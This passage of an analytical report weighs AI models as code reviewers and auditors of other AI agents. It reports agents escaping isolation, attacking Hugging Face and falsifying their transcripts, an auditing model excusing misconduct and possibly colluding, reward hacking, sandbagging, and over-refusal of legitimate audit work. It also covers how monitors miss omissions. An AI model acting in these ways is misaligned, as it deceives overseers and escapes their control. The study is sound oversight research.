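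Some problems may be hard for every model. Littlewood and colleagues showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make reviewers miss the same faults, even if nothing else connects them. Kohli tried to measure this effect using sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Disagreement among those people explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But problems that are hard for people may not be hard for models, so neither result rules out difficulty as a major cause.

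Finally, two models may interpret an ambiguous request in the same way. The interceptor specification could be read two ways on how to measure an angle, and some agents chose the reading that didn't match the reference program.

A model trained on different data should help with errors that come from shared training data, and a more capable model should help with hard problems, but neither can make up for a requirement that nobody wrote down.

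### An experiment that could settle the question for code

To find out what separate training adds to code review, researchers would need to vary the author, the reviewer and the context independently. They could take one model from each of two developers and collect programs that each model had submitted as finished. Hidden tests would identify the faulty programs, and people would remove cases in which a test required more than the request did. Both models would then review all the programs without being told which model wrote them.

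To match the reviewers for ability, the researchers could have A and B review code from a third developer's model, then adjust each one's effort until the two have similar catch rates and similar false-alarm rates.

Each model would review every program in three contexts: with only the code and the request, with the rest of the codebase added, and with the conversation in which the code was written added too. Either model can read a copy of that conversation, so the researchers could separate the effect of changing models from the effect of starting without the conversation. They could also have each model review its own code in the original session, to test whether treating the earlier messages as its own affects the review.

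Suppose the catch rates came out like this:

| Reviewer | Faults in A's code | Faults in B's code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 42% |

On average, the models would catch 41% of the faults in their own code and 51% of those in each other's, so having the other model review the code would add 10 percentage points. As with the pooled results for Claude and GPT-5.5, averaging largely cancels out any remaining difference in ability. The researchers would also need to compare false alarms the same way, because a model that simply flags more problems in other models' code would catch more of the faults there too.

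Repeating each review would show whether one review by each model finds more errors than two reviews by either model alone. Song made that comparison but had too few errors to tell. The experiment would need up to about 1,600 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between a model's reviews of its own code and its reviews of the other model's. Song planted 150, and Xiang and colleagues had 43 failed drafts. Cuadron and Gupta came closer, with 1,090 wrong implementations that all ten of their models reviewed, but those models differed in reviewing ability and all worked in the same context.

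## Whether reviewers go easy on their own work

A reviewer can let a fault through because it misses it or because it notices it but dismisses it as unimportant. Suppose a model writes a program that deletes expired accounts but ignores time zones, so it deletes some accounts a few hours early. When the same model reviews the program, it may miss the error. Or it may notice the error and call it minor, although it would have rejected another model's program for the same error. Only the second case is self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own work, or work like its own, more favorably than other work of equal quality.

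A reviewer that doesn't think of time zones needs more knowledge or a test that covers them, while one that notices the fault but excuses it might only need to see the code without any sign of who wrote it. The two problems are hard to tell apart, because either way the reviewer accepts its own faulty code more often than other models' faulty code.

### Separating bias from a fair verdict

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models recognise their own text and favour it. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without any training for the task, as Barkhordar and Thapa recount in *Style, Not Self* (2026). Models rated their own text higher even when people saw no difference in quality. Further training that made a model better at recognising its own text also made it favour that text more.

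A model that prefers its own work may be right, because a strong model often writes the better answer. Researchers therefore need an outside measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score that stands in for the answer's real quality. For code, hidden tests can provide this outside measure.

Even with the right answers to check against, a study can mistake poor judgment for bias. A model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, so it may also have to guess which of two answers is better, and a guess will favor its own wrong answer about half the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by running each comparison twice. The judge first compares its own inferior answer with a better one, then compares an equally inferior answer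 from another model with that same better one. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. The table shows results for six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on a set of everyday requests. A panel of three other models had decided which answer to each request was better.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Chance of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
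|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models were only guessing, although they look the most biased in the uncorrected figures. The larger models chose their own inferior answers less often, but more of those choices reflected self-preference. These results come from one family of older models on one dataset. Across all the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, about half of the findings lost statistical significance.

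### Style, and where the code appears

Barkhordar and Thapa tested self-preference on short Python programs. Two models judged the same pairs of programs. Each model had written one program in each pair, but the judges weren't told which. The researchers then subtracted one judge's results from the other's, which cancels out any preference the judges share because one program is better.

In 75.2% of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own program to DeepSeek-V3's. But DeepSeek also preferred Claude's program 64.2% of the time, so only 11 percentage points were self-preference. Three other pairings showed no clear self-preference.

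Much of Claude's extra preference for its own programs came from a preference for documented code. Claude nearly always added a docstring, a short description of what the code does, and it tended to choose the documented program even when neither was its own. When the researchers removed the docstrings, comments and type annotations from all the programs and replaced the variable names with neutral ones, Claude chose its own program 47.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's.

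Claude didn't need to recognise its code to favour it. When the researchers showed five models a single program and asked whether they had written it, the models' balanced accuracy was only 49% to 58%. But most were small or fast models, and the programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, so stronger models might do better with longer code.

A model may also judge the same code differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code changes either in a new conversation, where the user supplied the code, or in one where the code appeared as the model's own earlier reply. In a new conversation, the models rated a change that passed its tests higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in an earlier reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply.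 Ratings rose most for incorrect code.

In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The position of the code mattered most when the model really had written it. These results support using a fresh session more clearly than Song's experiment does, because the researchers compared ratings of the same code.

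Other results suggest that models don't generally defend their work once someone points out a fault. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four mid-tier models saw corrections to drafts that had broken one of the user's instructions. A program had already confirmed that the corrections worked. The models that had written the drafts rejected these corrections about as often as fresh models did. The study was too small to rule out a difference of less than about 13 percentage points. However, because the correction itself shows the model what is wrong, the test comes close to separating leniency from a failure to notice the fault.

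Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, also found no self-preference when they hid authorship. But labeling work "self" raised a judge's scores and labeling it "other" lowered them, regardless of who had done the work. This conflicts with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stating authorship has little effect. One possible reason is that Chae and colleagues used a task with no right answers, which makes it easier for a label to influence the score.

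### Judges that favour similar models

A different model may still go easy on the work it reviews if it is similar to the model that produced it. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% right, against 41% for the smaller Qwen).

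Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, as measured by CAPA. The relationship remained after they controlled for each model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. They compare this to job interviewers who favour candidates like themselves.

But the judges had only their own knowledge to rely on. A judge that would give a particular wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct whichever model gives it, and models that make mistakes similar to the judge's will give it more often. Shared mistakes could therefore explain the whole result, even if the judges did not favor similar models.

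A judge may also favour a model trained on its answers, a bias that Li, Sun and colleagues call preference leakage in their 2025 paper of that name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models judged these "students" against one another.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher judges it. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that. The score averages this excess over the two students. If both judges give the same win rates, the score is zero, even if one student is better.

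With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The researchers then used the students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
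| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative in the same family | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative in the same family | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up some of their teachers' style. Leakage was greater for programming and writing than for mathematics.

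This complicates the case for using another developer's model, because a reviewer may favour the work of a model that learned from its answers, even if different companies built the two. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for a customer to check whether one model learned from another. But the experiment measured which of two answers a judge preferred, so it doesn't show how often a related reviewer would accept faulty code.

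### Reviewing one's own code and other models' code

The most direct evidence on current code reviewers comes from the Amazon experiment, in which ten models reviewed their own and one another's code without being told which model wrote it. Cuadron and Gupta also compared each reviewer's verdicts on its own code with those on the other models' code.

| Reviewer | Own wrong code accepted | Other models' wrong code accepted |
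|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

For the other four reviewers, the difference was within 5 points in either direction and could be zero. They accepted more than 90% of all the wrong code, so they had little room to be more lenient with their own.

The GPT models also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. That difference of 27 to 31 points is similar to the 30 to 36 points by which they accepted more of their own wrong code. They were much less strict with their own code, but they told right from wrong in it nearly as well as in other models' code. A reviewer that merely overlooked its own faults would also accept more of its own wrong code, but it would have no reason to reject less of its own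 correct code.

The researchers removed identifying details from the version history, but the code kept its style. Even if the GPT models didn't recognise the code as their own, they may have trusted its familiar style, as Claude Haiku apparently trusted docstrings.

Another possibility is that the GPT models judged the code by their own reading of the request. Suppose a request says to round prices to the nearest cent but doesn't mention half cents. A reviewer that assumes half cents round up will write a test that requires this. The reviewer's own code will probably pass, and code that rounds half cents to the nearest even cent will fail, whichever rule the hidden tests use. This would explain why the models accepted some wrong code and rejected some correct code.

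A shared reading of the request seems a more likely explanation than style, because the reviewers could run tests, and a test's result doesn't depend on docstrings or variable names. But if a model reads each request the same way every time, a shared reading can't fully explain the results, because each model had produced both a wrong and a correct version. Researchers could test whether style matters by stripping it from the code, as Barkhordar and Thapa did, and repeating the reviews. If the GPT models still favoured their own code, style would be a less likely cause.

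A smaller experiment shows how a reviewer's own solution can interfere with its review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, which could show that its version worked but not that the original was wrong. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%).

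### What changing the reviewer does

Having a different model review the code prevents leniency towards its own work, but models also differ in how strict they are overall. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 submits 1,000 changes, of which 86 are faulty, as in the earlier example. At the rates above, it would catch about 8 of the faults by reviewing its own code. A GPT model would catch 41 to 54, but it would also reject 411 to 558 of the 914 sound changes, which few teams would tolerate for long.

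Having Claude Opus 5.5 review a GPT model's code, instead of the GPT model reviewing its own, could reduce false alarms. GPT models caught roughly 18% to 32% of the faults in their own code and rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 25% of the faults in other models' code and rejected about 8% of all correct code. These figures are averages over several models that wrote code, so the results for a particular writer and reviewer could differ. A team can check by running the proposed reviewer on past changes that the team already knows are good or bad.

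### Hiding authorship, written criteria and panels

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest that a label can distort a score. But the GPT models favoured their own code without seeing any names, so a team can't rely on hiding names alone.

Disguising the style has had mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Li and colleagues cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% by rewriting answers to remove their style.

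In a separate test on answers that people had compared, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its answers more often than it wrongly favoured their competitors, by 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers or changing the judge's instructions did not reduce this gap (18.7 and 18.3 points respectively), but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Removing comments from code could also take away information that a reviewer needs.

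Written criteria replace an overall verdict with specific yes-or-no questions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether programs would pass particular tests, without running them. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it passed its own programs on tests those programs failed, then divided this by the same rate for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If the rates were 30% and 20%, the ratio would be 1.5.

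The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a few judges were at or below 1. GPT-5's figure probably overstates the problem, because it judged 97% of the tests correctly, and the ratio of two small rates can be very large. Its ratio was still 7 to 15 in three of four groups of programs that were similarly hard to judge. But GPT-5 may have repeated the mistake it made when writing the program, rather than been lenient. Running the tests would avoid both problems.

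Judges in the same study did show much less self-preference when given criteria than when asked to choose between two answers. Criteria worked less well on subjective questions. On a medical benchmark, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness.

A panel limits the influence of any one judge. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose, but some bias remained. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Self-preference also fell when the researchers dropped criteria that judges often disagreed on. A team reviewing code could settle such disagreements with a test or by asking the person who made the request.

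## What happened when auditors relied on models

Auditors usually can't determine what AI agents did by running a test. The evidence is in the transcripts, and when there are too many for people to read, auditors have to rely on a model's account of them. That model may make mistakes, judge the agents too leniently, or even deliberately mislead the auditors.

All of these worries came up in an investigation in the summer of 2026. In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

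OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior...* (2026) reports their findings and how far they trust their own analysis.

### How the audit worked

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, that the transcripts alone contain as much text as roughly 10,000 novels. At ten hours a novel, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to read them.

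The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. About 5% of the agents under investigation had also run GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest had run an internal OpenAI research model.

GPT-5.6 Sol scanned the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a person. It read one context window at a time, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up the surrounding passages and wrote reports.

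The investigators read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts themselves. But the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and on some subjects the investigators did not have time to read much of it.

Some of this work was much easier to check than the rest.

| Task | Available check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find who wrote each of 100 random messages | Look for the message in the agent's transcript | Exact action found for 93, likely author for six more |
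| Estimate when each action happened | Compare 20 estimates with exact times from OpenAI | Within a few minutes |
| Find agents that considered warning a person | Read the flagged entries | Ten flagged, of which three to six were real |
| Find agents trying to deceive people | Read the flagged entries | A few fairly weak cases |

The investigators could compare the model's answers about the messages and the times with a record. For the other two tasks, reading the flagged entries exposed false alarms but not the cases the scan missed. The conclusion that agents hardly ever considered warning anyone depends on the scan having missed very few cases, and METR says its scans for deception can't rule out stronger examples.

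### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a figure for an early draft. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that didn't hold up when checked, but it also found some real examples of conflict between agents.

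The analysis agents also missed things. During the second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and had an analysis agent search for their authors in the 285 or so transcripts they had at the time. It found three, but OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. The error mattered because the investigators were using the search to estimate how much of the agents' activity they had seen. Three out of 15 suggested 20%, while a larger count by OpenAI put it at roughly 30%.

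An early scan for deception also missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. When the investigators scanned specifically for falsification, they found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, so the early scan may have missed them as much because of the model's instructions as because of its ability.

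METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted an agent's own account of events without questioning it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators had another analysis agent review the case. It replied that the first analysis agent may have overstated the concern, partly because the agent under investigation had "approval from the board". The board was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

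Both analysis agents ran the same model, and the second opinion was further from the truth than the first. This is only one case, but it shows why a fresh session of the same model can be a poor check on a judgment like this.

### Whether the reviewer was lying

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. As an agent in the incident, it had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. METR adds that reading the transcripts could have made collusion with other agents more salient to it. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught it if it had lied.

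An investigator can fairly easily catch a lie about what a transcript contains by asking for the passage and reading it. Leaving something out is much safer for a dishonest reviewer. If an agent copied a customer's passwords halfway through a transcript of three million tokens and the reviewer's summary didn't mention it, nobody would have a reason to open that part of the transcript, and anyone who did would find an omission that looked just like an honest mistake.

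Auditors could estimate how much a reviewer leaves out by adding transcripts that contain misconduct they already know about. If the reviewer reported 40 out of 50 such cases, its catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. This rate counts honest and dishonest omissions together, which is good enough for deciding how much to rely on the reviewer. The method fails if the reviewer can recognise the planted transcripts, because it could then report those and omit the real ones.

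### What the audit achieved anyway

The investigators think that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. But they say an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Three people reading for six days without AI would have made fewer mistakes about what they read, but they would have covered only a tiny part of the record.

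Albergotti reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, "semi-jokingly" called the result a "slop-vestigation". Albergotti concludes that using AI to monitor AI falls short today. That conclusion is fair for finer judgments, such as what an agent intended or whether something rare ever happened, but too harsh on the broad account of the incident. The broad account rests on thousands of messages and on behaviour that appears in hundreds of transcripts, so a reviewer could miss many of them and still get the main story right.

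Anthropic tested whether its pre-deployment audit could detect three models that committed sabotage. The automated auditing agent exposed only one of them by itself. Neither its overall measurements nor its report exposed the other two, but a person caught them by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An experiment with only three models isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that it's better to have a model choose what people read than to have it make the final judgement.

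### Would another developer's model have done better?

The investigators did their analysis with OpenAI models and don't report a comparison with Claude or Gemini, so any answer is an inference.

The ordinary errors probably had little to do with who trained the model. Claude might also have dropped data from a figure or invented a difference between two datasets. But it would probably have made these errors in different places, so comparing the two models' work could have exposed some of them. For example, if one model's figure covered 900 transcripts and the other's covered 1,300, someone would have asked why.

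Another developer's model seems more likely to have helped with the charitable readings, but that depends on their cause. A long transcript gives an agent's own reasons for everything it did, and reading millions of tokens of those reasons might sway any model. Training could also be responsible. Redwood Research's copy of the report mentions an OpenAI researcher's suggestion that the agents may have followed requests on the message board because they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If GPT-5.6 Sol had similar training, it may have been too ready to treat the board's approval as legitimate. A model without that training might have described the board as a group of accomplices.

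A reviewer model from another company would also be less likely to share any tendency of OpenAI's models to cover for one another. However, METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so a reviewer from one of those companies could be just as inclined to side with other agents.

A fairly small experiment would give a better answer. Auditors could remove anything that identifies the models from 200 transcripts that people had already read closely, then have GPT-5.6 Sol and an equally capable model from another developer describe the misconduct in each. Half of the transcripts should come from each developer's agents. If each reviewer understated more of the misconduct by its own developer's agents, that would be good evidence for using an outside model. If both understated the same cases, the auditors would do better to spend the money on human readers.

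Even with a different model, the audit would still have depended on OpenAI in other ways. The company supplied the transcripts and the credits, and it could redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A rival's model would also normally run on the rival's computers, so OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its confidential records.

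### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have cooperated on a smaller scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test for made-up facts, so they gave fewer wrong answers but were also less useful.

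The exercise is a good precedent for outside testing, because a company that designs tests around its own models' known weaknesses may overlook others. It provides little evidence on whether a different developer's model makes a better reviewer. Each company used its own tests and staff as well as its own models, and they didn't compare reviewers on the same transcripts. All the models are now several generations old.

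### Measuring reviewers on labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of transcripts of AI models working on research and software tasks. Human reviewers labelled a subset of the transcripts for misbehaviour, so auditors can use them to measure what share of the misbehaviour a reviewing model catches.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests of AI auditors on this set. They used two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept their prompt close to METR's to make the results comparable, even though two other Claude models refused the task when given this prompt.

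The study covered two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that measured its performance so that it always gave a pass, and every auditor flagged it. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by doing badly on a test to avoid being penalised for dangerous skills.

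At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The code reviewers in Amazon's experiment did much worse, with the best one catching less than a quarter of the faulty programs, but the tasks aren't comparable. A cheating agent often leaves plain evidence in its transcript, and may even explain the trick in its reasoning, while a program based on a misreading of the request can look correct.

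The sandbagging figure also has a caveat, because most of the cases were artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces, which could be easier or harder to find.

### The same reviewer on a million transcripts

Even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, 1,000 of which contain sandbagging, and its reviewer performs as well as the best ones in the test.

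| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No sandbagging | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flag in 63 is real. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four working years, and 200 cases would still be undiscovered. The company could lower the threshold to catch some of those, but it would then have even more false alarms to check. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't look like a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

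A reviewer's flags would be more reliable in the Hugging Face incident because so many of the agents took part. A reviewer with the same error rates would flag 560 of the 700 attackers and 25 of the other 500 agents, so 96% of its flags would be right.

A second model could reduce the number of flagged transcripts by checking only those the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 2,500 false alarms and 640 real cases would remain. But the two models would probably share more false alarms than that. With a correlation of 0.26, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between model families with one kind of probe, about 14,800 false alarms would remain. They measured that correlation on short factual claims, so it may be quite wrong for transcripts.

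### Why estimating how common misconduct is works better

Hall and Thompson think the same models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Auditors don't need to find every case to make an estimate, because they can correct for the reviewer's usual error rates.

For a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the true share of bad transcripts is

*x* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*).

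In the example, the reviewer flagged 5.075% of the transcripts, so *x* is (5.075% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 0.1%. This is correct only because the false-alarm rate was exactly 5%. If the rate had been 5.1%, the reviewer would have flagged 5.175% of the transcripts, and an auditor who still assumed 5% would have estimated the true share at 0.23%, more than double the actual 0.1%.

The method is much more reliable when the bad behaviour is common. If 10% of the transcripts were bad, the same small error in the false-alarm rate would raise the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

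For rare behaviour, it is better to have people check a random sample of the flags. A sample of 2,000 from the 50,750 flagged transcripts would contain about 32 real cases. An auditor who knew the reviewer's catch rate, which has to come from labelled transcripts like METR's, could use these to estimate that the full million contains about 1,000 cases, with a range of roughly 650 to 1,350. A random sample of 2,000 from the whole million would contain only about two cases, far too few for a useful estimate, so the reviewer helps a great deal even though nearly all of its flags are wrong.

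The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was more cautious when it used a model as a monitor to look for cheating in its own tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tried it on examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. It then reported its counts as minimum figures, which is reasonable as long as few of the flags are false. In the example above, the raw count of 50,750 flags could not serve as a minimum because it would be about 50 times the true number of cases.

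Neither the MALT results nor these calculations settle whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company. Hall and Thompson call this one of the main open questions and say they are beginning to work on it.

### Whether this kind of oversight will last

Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which partly explains how well reviewers do on transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the investigators could read statements by agents that the attack was outside their task.

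In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) asked how long such conditions will hold. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research. In an informal note on the report, Taylor describes the current situation as "pretty decent oversight. Not great, not terrible". But the report concludes that oversight relies on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods aren't ready to replace what would be lost.

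The report identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Models are already getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in them. Future models might reason without producing text, or store their memories in a form people can't read. The report also counts anything that weakens AI monitors as a threat, since developers increasingly use AI systems to read other systems' reasoning.

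UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about how serious some of these problems are. They were divided on whether models that reason without text will replace today's, and on whether it would be enough to watch a model's actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones. Some doubted that tempting a model to misbehave in a test gives meaningful evidence, and it is unclear whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest outside training.

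The disagreement over actions matters most for anyone choosing a reviewer. Two agents might each copy a database to a new server, one to make a backup the user asked for and the other to keep a copy the user can't delete. A reviewer has a good chance of telling them apart if they write out their reasoning. But if the reviewer sees only the commands, and these are identical, Xu's limit applies and no developer's model can do better than guessing.

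More recent evidence supports the report's pessimism. Since May, UK AISI has tracked these features while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) found that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

If the written reasoning becomes less useful, auditors may have to examine what happens inside the model. Taylor and colleagues consider this a promising backstop. Developers have started to use simple techniques, such as linear probes, in some products, but the more advanced ones are still too immature for most safety decisions. They also require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often don't have.

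## What open weights add to independent tests

Auditors can get that access when a developer publishes a model's weights. Open weights for the reviewer give the auditor control of the checking tool, while open weights for the model under review let the auditor experiment on it as well as read what it wrote. An auditor can have one without the other. For example, METR's investigators could have used an open-weight model to read OpenAI's transcripts, but they still couldn't have looked inside the OpenAI models that wrote them.

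### An open-weight model as the reviewer

In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate what the agents had done to its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), on its own machines. Agents using the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the attackers had touched.

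Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It doesn't give an error rate, and it has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it hosts them. But the case is good evidence that a hosted reviewer can be unavailable when someone needs it.

Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's machines. The same arrangement would let an AI developer avoid sending its confidential records to a rival. OpenAI, for example, could put an open-weight model on one of its servers, disconnect the server from the internet and let outside investigators use it there.

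Investigators who use a hosted model depend on its developer's permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's filters for hacking-related content caused problems at first in METR's audit. OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without these filters, a change they call "crucial for our work". It also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens each, scanning them all twelve times would take nearly 20 hours at the first limit and about two at the last. The company under investigation therefore controlled how much its investigators could read in the time they had. Auditors who run an open-weights model on their own hardware don't need this permission, although few could process 400 million tokens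 a minute.

In Hall and Thompson's study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to act as auditors at all, although the researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked. Refusal rates can also change between versions. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, although refusals had been frequent in its earlier tests.

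A provider can cut off an auditor partway through an audit. In August 2026, Ajay Agarwal was using an OpenAI model to judge answers from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that OpenAI revoked the access key for prohibited biological use. The tests included questions about dangerous biology, which are a normal part of a safety audit.

Open weights also let other people repeat a test. The company that hosts a model can change or retire it, and then nobody can check an earlier result. An auditor with the weights can save a copy and publish its checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that another team can confirm it has the same version. If the auditor saves the weights before writing the test, the model can't have seen the answers in training.

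Test results depend not only on the weights but also on the prompt and settings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

An auditor can train an open-weight model for a particular job, for example on past code changes labelled with the faults people later found. This training may not help with unfamiliar faults. Similarly, the classifier that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find shared errors did much worse on new kinds of claims.

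### A test that others can repeat

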